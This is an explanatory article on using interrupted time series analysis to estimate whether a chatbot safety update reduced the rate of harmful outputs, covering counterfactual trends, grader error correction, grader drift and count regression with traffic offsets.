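# Interrupted time series for judging whether a safety update reduced harmful outputs

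## What an interrupted time series is and why model developers would use one

An interrupted time series is a study design for estimating the effect of a change that took place on a known date. An analyst takes a quantity measured at regular intervals, such as deaths per month in a hospital, and estimates its trend before the change. The analyst then extends that trend past the date and compares it with what happened. The design suits changes that reach everyone at once, leaving no untreated group for comparison. Researchers have applied it to car-emission standards, limits on prescriptions, smoking bans and the running of intensive care units.

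A company that runs a chatbot faces the same kind of problem when it makes a safety update. A safety update is any change to the deployed system, made on a known date, that is meant to reduce harmful outputs such as dangerous or abusive answers. The company may swap in a newly trained model, reword the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), add a filter that blocks some answers, or route risky requests to a different model. Developers test such updates on prepared prompts before release, but they cannot tell from those tests whether the update worked on real users. The evidence for that is in the production logs, which record users' messages and the model's responses.

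The logs are divided into turns, each of which is one response by the model in a conversation. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each turn as harmful or not. The harmful-output rate is the number of turns labeled harmful per 100,000 graded turns, and the daily rates form a time series. The developer wants to know how much the update lowered this rate, if at all, compared with what it would have been without the update.

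Once the update is live for everyone, nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is the course the series would have taken without the update. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe it as the trend to expect if the earlier trend had continued. That continuation is an assumption, and most disputes about a particular study are about whether it holds. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty with a holdback, a randomly chosen share of traffic that keeps the old version for a time. But a holdback leaves some users with the less safe model, and developers often ask whether an update worked only after they have released it to everyone.

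### Why two averages mislead

In an invented example, a developer grades every turn for 60 days before a safety update and 60 days after it. Traffic is 100,000 turns a day before the update and 150,000 after. Just before the update, the rate is 40 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns and is already falling by 0.2% a day, perhaps because people who came to provoke the model are losing interest. The update immediately cuts the rate by 25%, to 30, and the slow decline continues.

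| Harmful outputs per 100,000 turns | With the update | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 60 days before | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Eve of the update | 40 | 40 |
| First day after | 30 | 40 |
| Sixtieth day after | 26.7 | 35.5 |
| Average of the 60 days after | 28.3 | 37.7 |

The developer wants the rate ratio, which is the average rate with the update divided by the counterfactual average over the same days. Here it is 28.3 / 37.7, or 0.75. Dividing the later average by the earlier one instead gives 28.3 / 42.5, or about 0.67, which would lead the developer to overstate the reduction in harmful outputs as a third.

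The two answers differ because the rate was already falling. The midpoints of the two periods are 60 days apart, and a decline of 0.2% a day lowers the rate by about 11% in that time. Multiplying the remaining 0.89 by the update's own effect of 0.75 gives 0.67. Comparing the two averages would have shown an 11% improvement even if the update had done nothing. If the rate had instead been rising by 0.5% a day, the two averages would have been almost equal, and the developer might have scrapped an update that was preventing a quarter of harmful outputs.

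Hospitals have made this mistake on a national scale. In January 2005 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement began its 100,000 Lives Campaign, which promoted rapid response teams and precautions against infection in US hospitals. After 18 months it announced that the campaign had saved 122,300 lives. Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar (2015), in *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, examined national figures for the 12 years before the campaign. Deaths per 100 discharges had already fallen from 2.72 in 1993 to 2.13 in 2004, and they kept falling at roughly the same pace, to 2.04 in 2006. They concluded that the campaign probably had no effect on the trend. They rank a plain before-and-after comparison as a weak study design, a single interrupted time series as intermediate, and one with a control series that the change did not affect as strong.

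An update can change a series in two ways. A level change is a jump at the date of the update. A slope change is the difference between the trend before the update and the trend after it. In the invented example, the level drops from 40 to 30 and the slope stays the same. A filter that blocks one category of answer should also cause a level change, because it takes effect on its first day. An update that makes the product less rewarding for persistent abusers might mainly change the slope, as they gradually leave. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise analysts to decide which change they expect before looking at the outcome, because choosing afterwards makes it easier to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect. Analysts usually estimate both changes with segmented regression, which fits one line to the series before the update and another after it.

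### From smog to hospital wards

The statisticians George Box and George Tiao worked out much of the early theory. Their paper *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) models the effect of an intervention on a series whose random errors depend on one another, and applies the method to Los Angeles smog and the consumer price index. It uses what are now called Box-Jenkins models, which predict a series from its own past.

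A technical report from the same year, Box and Tiao's *Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality* (1975), shows the reasoning in its simplest form. Box and Tiao had 180 monthly ozone readings from Azusa, California, ending in December 1970, when new emission standards for cars came in. They used only those readings to forecast the next 24 months, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. Most of the measurements fell below the forecasts. A general test of all 24 errors was close to the conventional 5% threshold, which is only suggestive. They then considered what effect the standards should have had. It should appear between June and October, because ozone is a summer problem, and be about twice as large in the second year, because twice as many of the new cars would be on the road. An effect with that pattern was enough to explain the shortfall. The forecasts served as the counterfactual.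 Intervention analysis proper instead estimates the model from data on both sides of the date, though Box and Tiao expected similar answers when the later period is short.

Health services researchers adopted the design soon after. Gillings, Makuc and Siegel (1981), in *Analysis of interrupted time series mortality trends*, presented segmented regression as a way to evaluate North Carolina's programme of regionalised care around birth. They traced 30 years of infant deaths in the programme's region and in a control region, but the programme itself could not be judged until seven years of later data existed. Unlike Box and Tiao, they made the simplifying assumption that errors in neighbouring years were independent.

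Two decades later Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*, explained the method through a case with an unusually clear break. In September 1981 New Hampshire's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of poor patients, stopped reimbursing more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who had been taking several drugs, the average number of prescriptions dropped almost immediately. Six months after the cap began, it was 2.8, which was 46% below the 5.2 predicted from the earlier series. There was almost no trend before or after the cap, so this was close to a pure change in level. After eleven months the state replaced the cap with a one-dollar charge, and prescriptions rose again, which makes it much less likely that the earlier drop was a coincidence.

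Hospitals now routinely use the design to judge changes in how they work, and it can reverse the conclusion suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison. In *Impact of physician shift work implementation on mortality and length of stay*, Nakae, Takiguchi and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency and critical care centre in Tokyo that moved its doctors from extended duty to fixed shifts in October 2023. Across 5,477 patients, the median stay in intensive care fell from 7 days before the change to 5 days after it. But the monthly series showed that stays were already getting shorter by about 0.12 days a month, and that they rose by 2.8 days at the changeover (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.2). Mortality showed no clear change by either method.

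The reversal is somewhat doubtful. The first comparison uses medians and the second uses monthly means, which a few very long stays can pull upwards. Nakae and colleagues also left out the pandemic, from April 2020 to early May 2023, so the earlier trend line crosses a three-year gap and rests on only about five months of data just before the change. The whole result depends on the counterfactual, which is uncertain here because a different line through those months could shrink the jump considerably.

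### What carries over to a model's logs

According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, the design needs a change with a clear date, an outcome that responds quickly or after a known delay, and records kept the same way throughout. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005 and preceded an 11% drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary events. A safety update meets the first two conditions at least as well, because its release date is recorded and the model's responses change from the first turn it serves. If the developer releases the update in stages, the analyst can treat the rollout as a separate period.

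Logs also provide far more data than ward records. Wagner and colleagues recommend at least 12 points before the change and 12 after, which takes two years for a monthly hospital series. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (Kikuyama, Ohbe and colleagues, 2026) needed eight years of admissions to two Japanese hospitals, covering 26,684 patients, to obtain 96 monthly points. *Effect of the SAFE-CARE nursing bundle on artificial airway-related complications* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 23 monthly points from 122 patients in one Chinese intensive care unit. It reports that ventilator-associated pneumonia, which had been rising, dropped at once when nurses adopted a new care routine and then declined further month by month. However, only three patients in the later group developed it, so the evidence for that further decline is weak. The invented developer has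 120 daily points and more than 5,000 harmful outputs after four months. It could get more points by counting hourly, but neighbouring hours resemble each other, so each point would add less information than an independent one.

The stability of the setting does not carry over. A ward may keep its staffing, equipment and routines for years on either side of a change. Chatbots, as Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, point out, change constantly through new models, new features, safety updates and altered usage limits, often under the same product name. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to four chatbot models twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, one of them at two effort settings. Three of the four changed their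 answers noticeably at some point in the month:

- Claude Sonnet 5 answered differently on several days, and on exactly those days it reported a later knowledge cutoff.
- Mistral's answers shifted in the middle of the month, when its chat interface changed, and stayed shifted.
- Claude Opus 5 turned markedly more neutral for five days in the week before its successor came out.

The changes were barely visible or not visible at all in the interface. One month is a small sample, but at that rate a 120-day log of one product would contain about three such changes besides the update under study.

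Outside researchers had seen level changes of this kind before. Cen and colleagues queried language models almost daily in the autumn of 2024, and *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes abrupt, lasting steps in the answers of models with no access to the internet. One step, in early October, matched a switch to a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers found no clear cause for others. A developer can look up its own releases, but it still has to separate their effects. Daily data help, but if another release follows the safety update by ten days, the analyst has only ten days of data before the second release can affect the results, however many turns each day contains.

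Published studies of model releases have mostly looked at what people say about the models. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a simple before-and-after comparison of Reddit posts in equal windows around each release. They found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 0.116 percentage points a week over three years, so two windows with midpoints four weeks apart would differ by nearly half a point even without a release. They also report that the share fell by an average of half a point around OpenAI's releases. If the midpoints were four weeks apart, the rising trend would have hidden about half of the improvement.

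*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to study 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with romantic AI companions, mostly on ChatGPT. The interruption was the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with little warning. The study used a word list to score each day's language for valence (how pleasant it is) and dominance (how much control it expresses). There was only a small immediate jump in these scores at the launch, but both slopes reversed. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day, while dominance had been rising by 0.00004 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00015 a day.

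These changes are small, since sixty days at the later slope lower valence by only about 0.02 on a scale from zero to one. The sample may also have shifted at the launch date, because Lee and colleagues collected posts in the last months of 2025 and included the newest as well as the highest-rated, which favours posts written after the launch. The series also records how members wrote about their companions, so it would look the same whether GPT-5 produced more harmful outputs than GPT-4o or fewer. Members can grieve over a change of model even if it made outputs safer. To find out whether harmful outputs rose or fell, an analyst needs to grade the models' responses in the same way before and after the launch.

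## Measuring harmful outputs the same way before and after the update

On 1 October 2015 the United States replaced the codes that hospitals and insurers use to record diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) ran an interrupted time series across that date on the insurance claims of more than 18 million people. In one widely used set of disease categories, recorded heart attacks immediately rose by 131.5% because the heart attack category had begun to include a type it had previously left out. A second classification that already included that type showed no meaningful change. In each of these two systems, about one category in six jumped or fell by 20% or more.

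New instructions to labelers can have the same effect. *Interrupted time series design* (Slavova, Costich and colleagues, 2018) studied injuries treated in Kentucky hospitals before and after the same date. The new rules required coders to record an injury as accidental when they did not know the intent. The share recorded as accidental rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share recorded as undetermined intent fell by 3.4.

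A developer's logs can have the same problem, because developers often label turns as they arrive and store the labels. If the grader or the written policy changed between the two periods, the stored labels reflect the change in labeling as well as any change in outputs. If the developer switched graders on the same day as the safety update, no regression can separate the two effects. The developer therefore has to regrade the stored text from both periods with a single grader.

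### From logs to a daily rate

The first step is to write down what counts as harmful, including how to label borderline cases. The choice of threshold can decide the result. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model graders, human labelers scored responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. A score of 3 meant some relevant information with significant caveats. Under that definition, an update that turned every 5 into a 3 would leave the harmful-output rate unchanged. A developer who wants to detect that change needs a second series that counts only the worst answers.

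The best unit for counting harmful outputs is usually the turn, because an update acts on each response. Some harms build up over a conversation without any single turn looking harmful, and these need to be counted per conversation. But a rate per conversation also depends on how long conversations are. If each turn carries the same small risk and the update shortens the average conversation from ten turns to eight, the rate per conversation falls by about 20% even though the model's answers are no safer. Similarly, a rate per user, meaning the share of users who received a harmful output, depends on how much each person uses the product.

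The grader should see the response the user saw, whatever the unit. Some logs keep the model's unfiltered draft. If the safety update is a new filter, a series built from those drafts will show no effect.

The hypothetical developer grades every turn. A developer who can't do that should draw a random sample each day, using the same rule before and after the update, and choose the sample size based on the smallest effect worth detecting. User reports and turns flagged by the production filter are poor substitutes, since the update may change what people report or what the filter catches. When harmful turns are rare, a simple random sample contains few of them, but weighted sampling can find more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's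 views that go to posts that break its rules. Pinterest samples posts more often if an existing safety model scores them as risky, then gives those posts proportionally less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. These samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation where the risk scores became much less accurate, the estimates barely moved, but their confidence intervals widened by 63%.

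The developer then freezes the grader. If the grader is a language model, this means fixing its version, prompt, policy text and settings, and how much of the conversation it sees. Pinterest stores these versions with each label and periodically relabels old samples so that they remain comparable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at OpenAI, which fixes a grader prompt for each type of misbehavior and reruns it after release.

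Finally, the frozen grader labels turns from both periods, preferably in one run, in random order, and with dates and version names removed. If the company hosting the grader changes it without notice during the run, the random order spreads the effect equally across both periods. This procedure requires the text of the turns, so a developer that deletes its logs after a month needs to save a sample before the update goes out.

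### What a constant error does to the measured fall

Even a frozen grader makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful turns that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless turns that it leaves alone. The flagged turns consist of the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake, so, with rates written as proportions:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

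Suppose the invented developer's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%. Just before the update, 40 of every 100,000 turns are harmful. The grader catches 32 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 99,960 harmless turns, which gives a measured rate of 42 per 100,000. Just after the update, 30 of every 100,000 turns are harmful. The grader catches 24 of them and again wrongly flags about 10 harmless turns, which gives a measured rate of 34. The true rate falls by 25%, but the measured rate falls by only 19%.

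| Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured before | Measured after | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| 80% | 100% | 32 | 24 | 25% |
| 80% | 99.99% | 42 | 34 | 19% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 132 | 124 | 6% |

If the grader misses the same share of harms in both periods, that share cancels out of the rate ratio and does not distort the comparison. False alarms do, because they add roughly the same number of flagged turns to each period. With a specificity of 99.9%, about three-quarters of the turns flagged before the update are harmless, and the measured improvement is much smaller than the real one. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rare violations, and Pinterest tunes its grader's prompt mainly to reduce false alarms.

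Common accuracy scores do not reveal the problem. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) warns that publishing a classifier's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, does little to guard against this bias. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the graders in the last two rows of the table would both have an F1 score of 0.89, yet one would show a fall of 19% and the other a fall of 6%.

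If the developer knows the two error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For counts per 100,000 turns, this means subtracting the 10 false alarms and dividing by 0.7999. The measured 42 becomes 40 again, and the measured 34 becomes 30.

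*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models. In the paper's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also works when the proportion of harmful turns differs between the human-labeled examples and the logs. A developer can therefore include extra harmful turns in the human-labeled examples, provided the grader misjudges them as often as it misjudges harmful turns in the logs.

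The error rates must refer to the same unit as the measured rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model grader checking AI agents that carry out transactions found about a fifth of the types of defect present. That figure cannot correct a per-turn rate, because a grader may recognize a type of defect and still miss most of the turns that contain it. On one dataset the grader flagged nothing. With sensitivity that low, a measured rate of zero provides almost no information about the true rate.

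### When the update changes the grader's mistakes

A grader's error rates may differ before and after the update, because a safety update often changes how a model writes. The updated model may apologize more, add warnings or give longer answers, and a grader may respond to those features as well as to the harm.

Suppose the update leaves the true rate at 40 harmful turns per 100,000 but gives harmful answers a milder tone, so the grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The grader now catches 24 harmful turns instead of 32, and with 10 false alarms in each period, the measured rate falls from 42 to 34. The developer would see the same fall if the update had cut the true rate to 30 and left the grader's sensitivity unchanged. Correcting both periods with the old error rates increases the apparent fall from 19% to 25%. A change in the grader's errors can also hide a real improvement. If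 the update does cut the true rate to 30 but adds long warnings that raise false alarms from 10 to 18, the measured rate stays at 42.

Changes of this size are plausible. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite 100 responses from other models, half of them harmful, in different styles. People who labeled the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. When the responses were rewritten to read like stories, the share of harmful ones missed by a grader called HarmBench rose from 12% to 36%, and the share missed by Google's ShieldGemma rose from 50% to 70%. Meta's LLaMA Guard missed no more than before, and rewriting responses as bullet points made little difference to any of the four graders tested. With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The large ones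 show that some graders depend heavily on style. A developer can run the same check on a grader before choosing it.

Safety training tends to produce apologies, which can bias a model used as a grader. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models as judges of which of two sources was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the bias but did not remove it. A grader that labels one turn at a time instead of choosing between two may be less affected.

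A grader may be least reliable when the update swaps in a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the resulting gap.

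This case is extreme because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.80 for the invented grader. But Fiedler also found a milder failure on mathematics questions, where the grader's error rates did not differ detectably between the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting both with the same error rates put Gemma clearly behind. A developer therefore cannot assume that one set of error rates is adequate for the periods before and after an update just because a test found no difference between the rates in each.

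### Graders also age

An unchanged grader can become more or less accurate as the traffic changes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

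Retraining prevented most of the decline. The researchers set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. Over the whole period, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while one retrained every week caught 99.7%. The weekly retraining needed no new human labels because the detector was trained on its own earlier classifications. That worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. On two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had drawn harmful answers.

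The dates in this dataset are partly simulated. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on them, and Piet and colleagues used the votes to guess which ones people would have tried on a given day. The detector also classified requests, whereas the grader in a safety study mainly needs to judge responses. A second detector, which tested whether a suspicious request made a model give harmful answers, missed more jailbreaks overall but did not get worse over the ten months. Graders that judge outputs may therefore lose accuracy more slowly.

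In an interrupted time series, a grader that slowly loses sensitivity is less of a problem than one that changes suddenly. If the invented grader lost sensitivity as fast as the fixed detector did, the measured rate would drift down by about 2% over 120 days, which is small compared with a 25% drop on one date. Retraining the grader mid-study could do more harm. In the final month, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%, so switching to the retrained one would have raised the number caught by more than 5% overnight. A developer should keep retraining the filters that protect its users, but not the grader that measures the update.

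The grader may also age faster after the update. If familiar jailbreaks stop working, people will try ones that are new to the grader, and its sensitivity may start to fall faster. The measured rate would then show a downward slope change that looks like a growing benefit.

### Human labels from both periods

The remedy for all of these problems is to have people label a sample of turns from before and after the update, and to estimate the grader's errors separately for each period. The same reviewers should label both samples, mixed together with the dates removed. Reviewers will disagree on some turns. Pinterest handles this by checking its grader against the majority label from three people.

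A random sample of turns is nearly useless for this purpose. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 harmless turns in the logs and the developer checks how many the grader flagged. At a specificity of 99.99%, the grader would flag one of them on average. Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate then gives a standard error of about 12.5 per 100,000, which is larger than the fall from 40 to 30 that the developer hopes to detect.

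Reviewing the turns that the grader flagged takes much less work, since the invented study has only about 5,600 in 120 days. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this approach. People label flagged responses, and the researchers multiply the flagged rate by the share that is actually harmful. In the invented example, that share is about 76% just before the update and 71% just after it. This adjustment lowers the measured rates from 42 to 32 before the update and from 34 to 24 after it, and the rate ratio is again 0.75.

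The developer needs a separate share for each period even if the grader has not changed, because false alarms make up more of the flags as true harms become rarer. Using 76% for both periods would leave the apparent fall at 19%, the same as with no correction.

Reviewing flagged turns removes the false alarms but does not find the harms that the grader missed. Before the update there are 8 of these per 100,000 turns, so people reading 10,000 random turns would probably find one or none. The developer can look for them with the weighted sampling that Pinterest uses, taking the risk scores from a different model so that the search does not miss the same harms as the grader. If it still finds too few to compare the two periods well, it should report how large a change in the grader's sensitivity would explain the result. Here, a drop from 80% to 60% would account for the entire improvement,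 and readers can judge whether the new model's style makes that likely.

The final estimate should include the uncertainty in these human labels. If reviewers check 500 flagged turns from each period, the uncertainty from that check alone gives the rate ratio of 0.75 a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.81. If the developer also estimates sensitivity in each period, from the equivalent of 200 randomly chosen harmful turns, the interval widens to about 0.66 to 0.85, and running the automatic grader on more turns would not narrow it.

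A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data, can combine these sources of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew the papers, redrew the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the range supported by 164 human-labeled pairs, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. The researchers assumed the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs. For a safety update, the developer should instead redraw separate error rates for each period, correct the daily series, and re-estimate the update's effect in every round.

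Other methods make better use of the same labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with newer estimators, including prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's verdicts on that sample and on the full data. If the grader is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels and does not magnify the grader's errors. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only method that correctly ranked Gemma ahead, although it overstated the lead at about 15 points. It needs human labels from each model, which a developer should be collecting anyway.

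Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if these measures are poor or differ between models. Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected rate. It corrects the rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula only when false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's disagreement with people approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. In the invented example, false alarms make up 10 of the 42 flagged turns per 100,000, which is more than a tenth, so the developer should correct the series before fitting a statistical model to it.

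## Separating the harmful-output rate from traffic volume

After correcting for the grader's mistakes, the hypothetical developer counts 40 harmful outputs on the day before the update and 45 on the first day after it. Traffic rose from 100,000 turns to 150,000 between those days, so the rate fell from 40 per 100,000 turns to 30, even though the count rose. At the old rate, 150,000 turns would have produced 60 harmful outputs, so the update prevented about 15 that day.

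A regression on the daily counts alone would miss this. It would compare the 45 with the 40 that the earlier trend predicts and estimate a rise of 12.5%. If the counts varied only by chance, 60 days on each side would give that estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 26%. This would look like solid evidence that the update had failed, and the developer might withdraw it.

### Putting traffic into the model

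Analysts usually handle this with Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of independent events. A simple version for an interrupted time series is:

log E(Y) = log N + b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × update

E(Y) is the expected number of harmful outputs on a given day, N is the number of graded turns that day, and "update" is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient b₁ describes the existing trend, and b₂ describes the level change. Statisticians call log N the offset.

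The equation starts from an assumption about the rate, E(Y) / N. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line with a jump at the update, then:

log E(Y) − log N = b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × update

Moving log N to the right-hand side gives the first equation. Its coefficient is one because nothing has multiplied log N. This means that if the rate stays the same, twice as many turns should contain twice as many harmful outputs.

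In the example, the count rises by a factor of 1.125, whose logarithm is 0.118. The offset accounts for the growth in traffic, which is log 1.5, or 0.405. That leaves −0.288 for b₂, and the exponential of −0.288 is the correct rate ratio, 0.75. With purely random variation, its 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.84.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues used population as the offset in their study of Italy's smoking ban, but they note that this isn't essential when the population is fairly stable. The population they studied varied by less than 3% during 2004 and 2005. The invented developer does need an offset, because its traffic grows by half in a day.

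A developer could instead divide each day's count by its turns and fit an ordinary regression to the rates. This removes the effect of volume but ignores how precise each day's rate is. Four harmful outputs in 10,000 turns and 40 in 100,000 give the same rate, but the typical error from chance alone is 50% in the first and 16% in the second. Reitan and Nielsen (2016), in *Do Not Divide Count Data with Count Data*, simulated studies of insects visiting flowers and found that count models with an offset had a much better chance of detecting real effects than models of visits per flower. The number of flowers in their simulations varied mostly between 10 and 1,000, and they expect dividing to reduce the chance of detection less when the number varies less. Dividing would lose little for a developer who grades every turn but could lose a lot if the size of the daily sample varies widely.

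### Checking whether the rate depends on volume

Fixing the coefficient of log N at one assumes that traffic volume does not itself change the harmful-output rate. Feng (2022), in *Zero-inflated models for adjusting varying exposures*, calls this assumption "quite restrictive". A developer can test it by estimating the coefficient instead. If the estimate is clearly below one, the rate tends to be lower on busy days. At 0.5, for example, a 50% rise in traffic would lower the rate by 18% even without a safety update.

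The test needs traffic that varies within each period. If volume were exactly 100,000 every day before the update and exactly 150,000 every day after it, the regression could not separate the effect of volume from the effect of the update. Real traffic usually varies by day of the week. If weekend traffic were 30% lower than weekday traffic, the 120 days of data would determine the coefficient to within about 0.2. Even if the true coefficient were 0.8, the growth in traffic would have lowered the rate by only 8%, much less than 25%.

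An estimated coefficient far from one is a reason to investigate, but it does not give the developer a better correction for traffic. People who use a chatbot on Sundays may ask for different things from those who use it on Mondays, and a permanent rise in traffic may bring a mix of requests unlike either day's. It is safer to keep the coefficient at one in the main analysis and, as a check, also report the results with the coefficient estimated.

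### When counts vary more than chance allows

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. A day with an expected count of 40 should have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so about 95% of such days should fall between 28 and 52. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Counts of harmful outputs are especially prone to it because the outputs arrive in batches. One persistent user may obtain several in an afternoon, or a jailbreak may spread through a forum. If harmful outputs always came in batches of four, the variance would be four times the mean.

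Overdispersion does not normally bias the estimated effect, but it makes the standard errors too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. *A demonstration of modeling count data with an application to physical activity* explains the usual correction. The analyst divides a measure of the model's misfit by the residual degrees of freedom, which are the number of days minus the number of fitted coefficients. One common version is:

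dispersion = sum of [(Y − fitted count)² / fitted count] / (days − coefficients)

A dispersion near one fits the Poisson assumption. Quasi-Poisson regression keeps the Poisson estimates and multiplies their standard errors by the square root of the dispersion. In the invented example, a dispersion of 4 doubles the standard errors and widens the interval for the rate ratio from 0.67–0.84 to 0.60–0.93. With a dispersion above about 7, the interval would include 1, and the developer could no longer rule out that the update had no effect.

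The correction for overdispersion made little difference in the smoking-ban study, where it moved the upper end of the interval from 0.933 to 0.953. It would matter much more in *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net replace indoor residual spraying*, a study of monthly malaria cases in Côte d'Ivoire. That study found a dispersion of about 118, so the corrected standard errors would be nearly 11 times as large.

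The malaria researchers preferred negative binomial regression, which assumes that the underlying rate varies from one period to the next. It sets the variance to μ + μ² / θ, where μ is the expected count and θ is estimated from the data. Because of the squared term, larger counts show more overdispersion. If the true harmful-output rate fluctuates by 15% from day to day, the dispersion is 1.9 for a daily count of 40 and 91 for a daily count of 4,000. *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions*, a British study, shows a similar contrast, with a dispersion of 1.4 to 7 for hospital admissions and 118 to 1,356 for prescriptions, which were far more numerous. Grading more turns therefore helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce real fluctuations in the rate.

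The choice between the two methods matters most when counts vary greatly over the series, because negative binomial regression gives relatively less weight to the periods with the largest counts. *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting* applied both methods to reports of hearing problems in a US vaccine safety database, with the logarithm of the total number of reports as the offset. The estimated rate ratio after the first COVID-19 vaccine authorization was 7.1 (95% interval 1.6 to 31) with quasi-Poisson regression and 5.6 (3.3 to 9.6) with negative binomial regression. The invented developer's counts stay between about 40 and 45, so the two methods would give nearly the same answer.

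### Which turns belong in N

N should be the number of turns in which the grader could have found harm. This is the total number of turns if the developer grades every turn, or the sample size if it grades a random sample. Similarly, *Spatial Hurdle Models for Predicting the Number of Children with Lead Poisoning* uses the number of blood tests in each neighbourhood as the offset, because an untested child cannot appear in the count.

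Using the wrong N can badly distort the result. Suppose the developer grades 5,000 random turns a day throughout, while total traffic rises from 100,000 turns a day just before the update to 150,000 just after it. The sample contains an average of 2 harmful outputs a day before the update and 1.5 after it, so the correct rate ratio is 0.75. If the analyst uses total traffic as the offset instead of the number of graded turns, the rates become 2 per 100,000 and 1.5 per 150,000, and the ratio drops to 0.50. The update then appears to have reduced the harmful-output rate by 50% instead of 25%.

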